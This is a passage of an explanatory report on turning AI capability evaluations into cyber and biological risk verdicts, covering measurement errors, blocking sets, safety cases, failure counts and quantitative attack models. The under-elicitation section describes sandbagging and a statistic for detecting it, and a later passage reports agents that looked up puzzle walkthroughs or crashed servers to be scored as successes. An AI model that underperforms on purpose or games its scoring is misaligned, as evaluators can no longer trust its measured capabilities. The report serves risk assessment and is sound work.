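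The horizon also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR assumes a smooth S-shaped curve, which leaves little room for failures on very easy tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passes every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This raises the model's success rate but lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve becomes steeper. Reading the crossing directly off the success rates, as in the System W example, avoids this problem but relies heavily on the few tests near the crossing.

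Wrong difficulty scores distort the result in a more predictable way. METR found that its estimates of how long a task takes people could easily be off by a factor of three or four. When some easy tests are scored as hard and some hard ones as easy, the curve becomes flatter. This tends to raise a level read at 10% and lower one read at 80%.

**Under-elicitation** means that evaluators didn't get the system to show all it could do, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or too little computing time. AISI found that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and that some took up to 50 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the tokens a model needs grow with the time the task would take a human expert. A fixed budget therefore hides successes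 mainly on the hard tasks, which is where the 10% crossing lies. A success rate that is still climbing when the budget runs out is a sign of under-elicitation. The rate may keep climbing for a long time as the budget grows, because in AISI's tests each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

Refusals lower the score of a system that could have done the task. Open refusals are easy to spot, and evaluators can count them separately or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. A model may also underperform on purpose without saying so, which researchers call sandbagging. One warning sign is that a model fails easy tests but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be as cautious as possible on some questions of a safety benchmark. A statistic based on such patterns detected at least 80% of these cases and wrongly flagged 10% of normal models.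 If a model holds back equally on every question, the pattern looks normal, and evaluators need its earlier results to notice the drop.

**Saturation** occurs when the tests are too easy. If a system passes nearly everything at the highest difficulty, its curve never reaches the crossing, and evaluators can report only a lower bound, such as "V8 or higher". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the limit, AISI could no longer calculate time horizons, because its longest task takes a person only 12 hours. Saturation is especially likely to hide the 10% crossing, because finding it requires tests that the system nearly always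 fails. For System W, tests up to difficulty 5 would have been enough to find the 50% crossing, but finding the 10% crossing required tests at difficulty 7.

**Contamination** makes a system look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the solution in its training data or look it up during the test. One check is to compare results on public and private tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and the model is unusually good at other tasks of the same type. A gap like this is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination.

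Records of agents' actions can settle some of these cases. CAISI found that models had looked up walkthroughs for security puzzles online. It also found models that crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. The automatic scoring counted such attempts as successes, although they show very little skill in exploitation. Evaluators who find such attempts should mark them as failures on the exploitation test and recalculate the capability level.

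## Deciding whether any path is open

The any-one-set rule gives a clear answer if the assessor knows every capability level exactly. But measured levels contain errors, so a system that seems to fall just short of a path's requirements may still be able to complete it. The assessor has to estimate how likely this is and decide how much doubt is acceptable.

### How errors combine

System Y in the data-theft example exactly meets all three minimums on path B, so the rule counts that path as open. But suppose each of Y's true levels is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below the measured level. Y then has a 50% chance of meeting each minimum. If the three measurement errors are independent, its chance of meeting all three minimums is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

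The probability that a path is open depends heavily on whether the measurement errors are independent. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of meeting each of a path's three minimums. If the errors are independent, the path is open with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the system meets either all three minimums or none of them, perhaps because the same mistake affected all three measurements, the probability is 0.8.

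Correlation has the opposite effect when the assessor combines several paths. If three independent paths each have a 10% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the paths are either all open or all closed, the chance is 10%.

An assessor who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the chance that a single path is open. Given the right chance for each path, the same assumption makes the assessor overestimate the chance that at least one is open. These two mistakes don't generally cancel out. Here is the combined effect for three paths with three separate minimums each:

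| Chance of meeting each minimum | At least one path open, if independent | At least one path open, if all stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 8% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 10% |

The assumption is most harmful for systems that look weak, which an assessor is likely to clear. In the 30% row, the list would need about 13 separate paths for the independent figure to match the correlated one.

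The last column needs no multiplication. It assumes that whenever one minimum is met, every more likely minimum is met too. A path is then as likely to be open as its least likely minimum is to be met, and the chance that at least one path is open equals the chance for the likeliest path. This is the same calculation as for the margin, with probabilities instead of levels.

### Do capabilities rise together?

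Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

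But the correlation is far from complete. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main factor captures only about half of the variation. A weaker factor separates models that are good at acting as agents but worse at vision and maths, most of them Anthropic's Claude models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations, because a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Among models released in the same month, scores on different benchmarks may be much less correlated. General benchmarks also don't measure lateral movement or evasion separately.

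These correlations matter most when evaluators haven't tested a capability well. If a new model is surprisingly good at exploitation, the assessor should also raise their estimate of its ability to evade detection. Once evaluators have measured every capability carefully, correlations still matter if the remaining errors have a common cause. Under-elicitation is often such a cause, since too small a token budget can lower every measured level at once. Luck mostly affects each test separately. Errors that make a model look less capable than it is are therefore probably the most correlated.

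It seems sensible to calculate the chance that a path is open twice, once assuming independent errors and once assuming fully correlated errors, and report the range. For example, System Z (V7, S2, L5, E3) misses path A by one level of evasion. Suppose the assessor gives it a 90% chance of truly having at least V6, 60% for L5 and 30% for E4. The chance that path A is open is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%, if the errors are independent, and 30% if they are fully correlated. Path C needs V8 and L7. If the chances of those are 20% and 5%, including path C raises the independent figure to 17% and leaves the correlated figure at 30%. Based on the measured levels alone, no path is open, but that conclusion has between a 17% and a 30% chance of being wrong.

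### The burden of proof

A developer could require proof that a path is open before acting, or treat the path as open until evaluators rule it out. Which is better depends on what each mistake would cost. If p is the chance that a path is open, M the cost of missing a real danger and F the cost of a false alarm, treating the path as open has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

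If missing the danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act on any probability of danger above 1%. With the 17% figure for System Z, the developer should act if missing the danger would be more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. With the 30% figure, the developer should act if it would be more than 2.3 times as bad.

False alarms harm people, although a missed danger can be much worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards respectively, explains that the company chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests to Fable. The filters therefore still block some harmless work, possibly including work by people defending their own networks.

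*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, argues that a requirement to prove danger biases verdicts towards "not crossed". A developer needs evidence about the whole process to say that a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, but can point to one missing piece to say that it hasn't. Nobody can ethically test the whole process from start to finish.

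A path is closed if even one capability it requires is missing. Developers go wrong when they treat an unproven capability as a missing one, because the path remains undecided if tests have merely failed to show that the model has the capability, rather than shown that it lacks it. The post proposes warning levels below the main threshold, tied to measurable signs such as how much human correction the model needs. Developers would commit to these levels in advance, so that partial evidence would lead to more protection instead of being dismissed as inconclusive.

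Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. OpenAI also relied on what it "cannot rule out" in rating GPT-6 Astra. This standard protects against wishful thinking, but it gets harder to meet as models improve, and a developer that can't rule anything out for any new model learns little from its verdicts.

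In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, and it admits that its uncertainty weakened the case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

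F in the formula depends on the response, so a developer can set different standards of proof for different measures. A filter that inconveniences few people might be worth adding when the chance of an open path is 2%, while withholding a useful model from everyone might require a 30% chance. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 roughly fits this approach. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns models that could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It still restricted access to some biological research capabilities.

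### Closing every path with a few weaknesses

An assessor can show that no path is open without measuring every capability. One proven shortfall in a required capability closes a path, and the same shortfall may close several paths.

In the data theft, path A needs V6, L5 and E4, path B needs S5, L5 and E6, and path C needs V8 and L7. The minimal blocking sets are {L}, {V, S} and {V, E}. Each includes at least one capability from every path, and removing any member would leave out at least one path. {S, E} isn't a blocking set because path C needs neither.

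How weak the system has to be depends on the combination:

| What evaluators show | Why every path is closed |
|---|---|
| L below 5 | All three paths need at least L5 |
| V below 6 and S below 5 | V closes A and C, S closes B |
| V below 6 and E below 6 | V closes A and C, E closes B |
| V below 8 and E below 4 | V closes C, E closes A and B |
| L below 7 and E below 4 | L closes C, E closes A and B |

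{L} is a blocking set by itself, but a milder weakness in lateral movement closes only path C, which is why the last row adds evasion. System Z fits only the last two rows, and both depend on its evasion being below 4, so evasion is the measurement to check again before anyone relies on the verdict.

To show that L is below 5, evaluators need one group of tests instead of four, and they can concentrate on difficulty 5 instead of finding the whole success-rate curve. If L turns out to be 5 or higher, they can go on to the other rows.

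The drawback is that the conclusion then depends on one measurement. Evaluators can add a backup by also showing that V is below 6 and S is below 5. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if the same mistake could make both wrong. A backup is more useful if evaluators test it differently, for instance with another team's tools.

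The argument from lateral movement also fails if the attacker supplies that skill. The paths then require only V6 with E4, S5 with E6, or V8 alone, so the remaining blocking sets are {V, S} and {V, E}. The criminal group described earlier already has L7 and E6, which leaves only {V, S}. System X has S9, so it is dangerous in that group's hands despite its weak lateral movement. For threats that involve skilled people, the assessor should look for a blocking set of capabilities that those people can't easily get elsewhere. The argument would also fail if the assessor had overlooked a path that needs no lateral movement.

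### Safety cases built on inability

Developers can set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simple version for AI, in which the developer argues that a model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below several capability limits.

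*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an inability argument for cyberattacks. It divides the top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into claims about particular threats, such as a person with technical skills but no security expertise attacking critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model wouldn't raise that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting software flaws. The tests are two groups of security puzzles, with pass marks based on how well people at each level do without the model.

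The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators may feel commercial pressure to pick tasks the model is bad at, or a hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators do.

To save work, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" threats, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if a model can't enable these, it probably can't enable harder ones. This reasoning is sound when the harder threats need at least as much of every capability, but not when the paths need different capabilities. An assessor who considered path A the easiest and tested only that would clear System Y, even though it can complete path B.

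The argument doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, since nobody can list them in advance. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan to revise the safety case or take the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might happen faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Monitoring may also miss harm from models whose weights are public.

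Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions give each one a probability. That would bring back the problem of correlation. A case that needs 20 claims, each 98% likely to be true, has a 67% chance of holding if the claims are independent, and a 98% chance if they are either all true or all false.

### What replaced them

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for models that automate AI research. To rule out both, Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. This inability argument in effect used a blocking set with one member, and it worked only while models were bad at such tasks.

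By February 2026, that was no longer clearly so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out its AI research threshold. Anthropic still ruled it out, based mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools available then or soon afterwards, although some thought it could with powerful enough tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's view of the risk rested primarily on those 16 people. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 16 separate tests would be, because colleagues who use the same model in the same company can easily share blind spots.

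Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but doesn't prescribe which tests to use. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument is about whether people could get dangerous help from the model in practice, and would probably rest on restrictions that are hard to get round and precautions against theft of the model. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on deciding whether a model had crossed each threshold and more on the overall level of risk. The model had reached the top of many of the most objective tests, which left the company with noisier evidence such as trends and users' opinions.

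Safeguards can also make the verdict on capability less important. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, although it isn't sure of this. It applies the corresponding protections and judges the remaining risk low but not negligible. The question then becomes whether the protections are adequate. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considers Google DeepMind's account of its security against theft credible, but judges that level of security inadequate to prevent misuse of the models of the time.

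Inability arguments are still used at the highest thresholds. Anthropic argues that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 because it produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, gives badly calibrated technical advice, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The argument relies on these weaknesses forming a blocking set, so it works only if they are real and the team using the model can't make up for them.

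No expert who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it as useful as a world-leading specialist, and the biologists gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But in another exercise, five biologists worked with experts in using language models to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell general microbiologists' plans from plant disease specialists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. People with good general training may therefore be able to make up for some of the model's weaknesses, though specialists still noticed details that the model missed.

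*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach CB-2 but criticises how much the verdict depends on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemical weapons. The review estimates that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources the model had, which could have made the model look weaker than it is. It also objects that no independent group checked the conclusion. These criticisms seem fair, because a verdict that relies on a model's weakness is only as strong as the attempts to disprove that weakness.

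### How many failures are enough

Evaluators who want to show that a system can't do something have to decide how many failed attempts to require. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, explains the calculation. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, evaluators need that probability to be 5% or less. With p = 10%, this takes 29 failures, since 0.9²⁸ = 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%.

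| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all n attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe this approximation, known as the rule of three, as very accurate for large samples. Evaluators need more attempts to rule out a given rate if any attempt succeeds. To exclude a 10% success rate, they need 29 attempts with no successes, or 46 with one.

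Many evaluations are too small to show that a path is closed. AISI's published results for its 32-step network attack come from ten attempts per model. Ten failures out of ten would exclude only success rates above about 26%. A criminal who can send an agent against 1,000 companies would expect one success even at a rate of 0.1%, and excluding that rate would take nearly 3,000 attempts without a success.

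The attempts must also be independent, so running one test 29 times isn't enough. To claim that a system would succeed against fewer than 10% of targets of a certain kind, evaluators need 29 different tests, chosen to represent those targets.

The chance that a system is below the limit depends on what the assessor believed before the test as well as on the result, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance. Suppose the assessor thinks the success rate is either 10% or zero. If both seem equally likely beforehand, 29 straight failures reduce the chance that the rate is 10% to about 4.5%. If the previous model did well and the assessor starts out 90% sure that the new one succeeds 10% of the time, the same failures still leave a 30% chance. When a failure is surprising, evaluators should look for a fault in the test before they clear the system.

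To close the data-theft paths with the blocking set V and S, evaluators must show that the system is weak in both. Requiring 29 failures for each keeps the risk of wrongly clearing the system at no more than 5%, because if the system isn't weak in one of them, the evaluators have at most a 5% chance of concluding that it is. The risk is higher if evaluators try several blocking sets and report whichever works. A system that only just meets path A could then be cleared by chance failures in the tests of L, V or E, and the risk of a wrong verdict rises to about 13% if the tests are independent. Evaluators should therefore choose their blocking set before they see the results, or require more failures.

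Running more attempts does not fix tests that are unlike the real task or that give the system too little time. A model may also underperform on purpose. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can do this, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure.

### When to test again

A verdict that no path is open goes out of date as AI systems improve. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new assessment when a model had the equivalent of four times the computing power of the last model the company had fully tested, or when six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. These triggers are easy to apply, but they don't take into account whether a system is one level or five levels away from a path.

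The shortfalls allow a more specific schedule. For each capability, the assessor divides the missing levels by the expected progress per month. A path opens only when its slowest capability arrives, so the assessor takes the longest of these times for each path, and then the shortest result over all the paths. Suppose systems like Z gain half a level a month in exploitation and lateral movement, a fifth of a level in social engineering and a tenth in evasion:

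| Path | What Z still lacks | Time until the path opens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 level of E | 10 months |
| B | 3 levels of S, 3 of E | 30 months |
| C | 1 level of V, 2 of L | 4 months |

Path A has the smallest margin in levels, but path C opens first because it doesn't depend on evasion. An assessor who looked only at the margin would therefore monitor the wrong capability.

However, four months is too long to wait, because Z's measured levels may be too low. If its lateral movement is really 6, path C could open in two months. Progress can also jump when a developer releases a new model, so each new model needs at least a quick check, regardless of the schedule. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a May 2026 finding by AISI that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone had been doubling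 every few months. If that length doubles every three months, it quadruples in the six months that Anthropic's old rule allowed.

A model that doesn't change can still become more dangerous when people build better tools for it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental set of tools as with the standard one. When such tools appear, or when experts lower one of the minimums, developers should therefore retest models already in use.

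Anthropic found that its laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. If path C could open in two months and a thorough study takes three, the developer can't wait for the result before deciding on safeguards. Instead, it can run the faster tests of V and L every few weeks and decide in advance which results would make it treat the path as open.

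## Estimating likelihood and harm along each path

Under the any-one-set rule, a system that barely meets the minimums on one path gets the same verdict as a system that far exceeds them on five. The rule also ignores how many people would use a path and how much damage they would do. An assessor needs this information to choose which danger to deal with first or to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The usual method is to estimate four quantities for each path: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their product is the expected harm per year.

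### An example with two paths

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to steal company data. On the exploitation path, the agent gets in through a software flaw. On the deception path, it tricks an employee. Either way, it must then move through the network and get the data out. Experts have set the minimum for every step at a 50% success rate. Criminals make 100 attempts a year on the exploitation path, and each success does $1 million of damage. They make 400 attempts on the deception path, where each success does $0.5 million. All these numbers are invented:

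| System | Exploits a flaw | Deceives an employee | Moves through the network | Gets the data out | Open paths | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 50% | 10% | 50% | 50% | exploitation | $17.5 million |
| R | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | both | $219 million |
| T | 45% | 45% | 90% | 90% | none | $109 million |

System Q completes the exploitation path 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), which means 12.5 thefts and $12.5 million of damage a year. It completes the deception path 2.5% of the time, which adds $5 million.

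Q and R get the same verdict, although R does over twelve times as much harm. The verdict on System T is more worrying, because the assessor clears it even though it does six times as much harm as Q. T gets in slightly too rarely to meet either minimum, but it is so reliable afterwards that it completes each path 36% of the time. Extra requirement sets could cover such trade-offs, but it might take many.

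Adding up the harm from the two paths assumes that they are separate attacks. If criminals can use both against the same company, the result depends on whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders. If it doesn't, an agent like T can try both ways in. It will get in 70% of the time (1 − 0.55 × 0.55) and complete the theft 56% of the time. If a failure does alert the defenders, the agent can try only one way in, and its chance of completing the theft stays at 36%. Treating the two complete paths as independent would give 60%, which is too high because both paths depend on the same later steps.

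### The any-one-set rule as a limiting case

In a quantitative model, the probability of success at a step usually rises gradually with capability. On the S-shaped curve from item response theory with a steepness of 1, a system one level below the step's difficulty succeeds 27% of the time, and a system one level above succeeds 73% of the time. A steeper curve is closer to a jump from 0 to 1. With a steepness of 10, the same two systems succeed 0.005% and 99.995% of the time.

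Suppose every step's probability does jump from 0 to 1 at the minimum level. The probability Pᵢ of completing path i is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, so Pᵢ is 1 if the system meets every minimum and 0 otherwise. If the paths are independent, the probability that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ),

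which is 1 as soon as any Pᵢ is 1. This is the any-one-set rule. It is a quantitative model in which every step is either certain or impossible, and in which the assessor ignores the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.

The rule is therefore a good approximation when success rates fall steeply around the minimum. System W's success rate at exploitation fell more gradually, from 92% to 4% over four levels of difficulty, so the rule discards a lot of information about systems like it.

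### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from amateurs who trick companies into paying false invoices to elite state units that steal weapons designs. Other scenarios cover ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers.

The modellers built each attack from the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, such as initial access and lateral movement. They included a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Experts estimated the probability of success at each tactic, given success at the one before.

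Where a step can use several techniques, the modellers combined them with AND or OR, as in an attack tree, or with CHOICE. OR lets the attacker try every technique, while CHOICE allows only one. The models allow alternatives within a step, but each model follows a single path from start to finish. The modellers rejected attack trees with many paths because no single network could represent all the targets, data about particular networks is scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. They accept that using a single path makes each estimate harder, because an expert who gives one figure for lateral movement has to allow for every time the attacker might need it.

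One model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75–250 employees. The modellers started from about 700 criminals and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They kept only groups of about ten people that target companies of this size, both steal and encrypt the data, and get in through a software flaw. That left about ten groups. Without useful help from AI, each makes about 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery:

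10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

In the survey the modellers used, software flaws accounted for only 29% of ransomware incidents at companies of roughly this size, and stolen login details for 30%. The model leaves out groups that use stolen logins. If AI made stolen logins more useful, some groups might switch to them, and the modelled harm would fall even if total harm from ransomware rose. Estimating the total would require a model for each route.

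The modellers reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The modellers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five as marks on a scale. For each step, they asked experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed with an AI system that could solve every task up to a given mark.

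A benchmark is most useful for estimating a step in an attack when its tasks resemble that step. BountyBench includes exploiting public-facing applications, which is how the modelled ransomware attacks begin. Neither BountyBench nor Cybench tests persuasion, so the modellers had no close match for ransom negotiations. They used Cybench because its cryptography puzzles may give some idea of how well an attacker would encrypt the victim's files, but they acknowledge that the fit is poor.

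The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for one model, covering ten quantities at five marks each, so the modellers used this process only for ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the estimates in the roles of five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

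The modellers turned each set of answers into a probability distribution, then ran a simulation many times. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. Together, the runs produced a range of possible harms with a probability for each part of the range. Drawing every value in a run from the same expert kept a pessimist's high estimates together. Mixing experts within a run would have made extreme harms look rarer than any one expert's views implied.

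The modellers compared attackers without useful AI to attackers with the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. They also considered attackers with an AI that could solve all the tasks in both. The October 2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs, and the stronger AI raised the estimates further. AI systems have since completed AISI's 32-step network attack, so the estimates for the stronger AI are probably the better guide to the present.

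Estimated harm fell in the first setting for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted AI tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The decreases may therefore be due more to the method than to any effect of AI on the attackers.

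Claude's most likely values for ransomware against smaller companies show how small improvements combine. The last row covers all nine steps that can fail, including four that change little, and comes from multiplying the most likely values:

| Step | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
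| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |

No step improves by more than 17 percentage points, but the whole attack succeeds more than twice as often. If the assessor had set a minimum success rate of 50% for every step, the path would have counted as open in all three columns.

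Higher success rates also accounted for only part of the increase. Depending on the scenario, the main cause could be more attackers, a higher success rate or more damage per attack. Capability tests don't directly measure how many people will start using a system.

### Networks in which paths share causes

Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds that treat a system as risky above a line and safe below it. They propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables connected by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that point to it. Given new evidence about one variable, a computer updates the probabilities of the others. The nine cyber models are simple networks of this kind.

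A larger network can include several paths to the same harm. Jackson and colleagues place social engineering alongside exploit development and credential theft, and divide it into branches such as phishing and deepfakes. If better planning would make an AI system better at both deception and exploitation, the analyst can draw arrows from planning to both. A high planning score then raises the probability that each succeeds, so the analyst does not have to assume that the paths are independent.

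Analysts can also reason backwards from a harm to the most likely path. In the invented example, System Q causes 22.5 thefts a year, of which 12.5 start with a software flaw. If a company learns only that criminals have used Q to steal data, there is a 56% chance that they got in through a software flaw. For System T, the chance is 20%, because T is equally good at deception and at exploiting flaws, but criminals attempt deception more often. A company facing T should therefore probably put more effort into stopping deception.

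Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing in which the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. Its variables describe both the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and the defence, such as email filtering. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a company's filter worked that well and attackers didn't adapt, only about 1.5% of the AI's messages would get a click (0.0275 × 0.54), even though the AI would be just as skilled at deception.

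The phishing network is only an illustration. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities it needs. Filling in the tables also takes a lot of work, because a variable that depends on four others, each with three possible states, needs a separate estimate for each of 3⁴ = 81 combinations, unless the analyst can simplify the relationship.

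### Estimating to the nearest power of ten

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. The engineers work out which sequences of events could cause an accident and estimate the probability of each. They often base these estimates on the known failure rates of individual parts, but a neural network has no such parts.

Under their framework, assessors therefore place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands, for example with each band ten times as high as the one below. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and can use test results for paths that have been tested and theoretical arguments for the rest. The framework's workbook then combines the estimates for all the risks into a report card.

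Bands this wide are often precise enough for comparing paths. Suppose five paths each have between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a disaster in a given year. Their combined chance is at most 5 in 100, so the total is at most one band higher. Less likely paths still matter if there are many of them. Ten paths at 1 in 2,000 add up to about 1 in 200, so an assessor who dismissed each one as negligible would overlook as much risk as a single path in the middle of the 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 band.

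Wisakanto and colleagues also criticise developers' risk levels as too coarse to separate different degrees of danger. Their own bands are coarse too, but have numerical limits, so two assessors can at least tell whether they disagree.

### Should decisions depend on risk or capability?

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use that limit to help set capability thresholds. For now, they would base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because companies can't yet estimate risk reliably. Gekker and colleagues also prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds. The two approaches would often lead to the same decision, but Koessler and colleagues' approach gives outsiders a way to check a company's thresholds. If a company says V6 is the right minimum for exploitation, outsiders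 can ask how much harm it expects from a system at V6.

The report from a 2025 convening by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative favours quantitative risk tiers wherever modelling is possible. It argues, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, that modelling shows people "what risks a system actually poses, instead of simply whether a harmful capability exists".

*Toward Quantitative Modeling* adds that developers can't tell how much their safeguards reduce risk unless they measure risk. Suppose a safeguard stops half of all attempts to use System R for deception. R is as capable as before and both of its paths remain open, but expected harm falls by $73 million a year. Stopping half of the attempts at exploitation instead would reduce expected harm by only $36 million a year, but a developer that looked only at capability couldn't compare the two safeguards.

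The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the estimates. For cyberattacks, risk estimates can probably help set minimums, compare safeguards and catch systems like T that narrowly miss the minimums. For biological weapons, capability thresholds seem a better basis for decisions because there are so few past attacks to learn from.

### Disagreement, adaptation and false precision

Experts often differ widely in their estimates. In the ransomware model, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in harm than Claude's answers did, sometimes more than ten times larger. The human experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer however difficult the task was.

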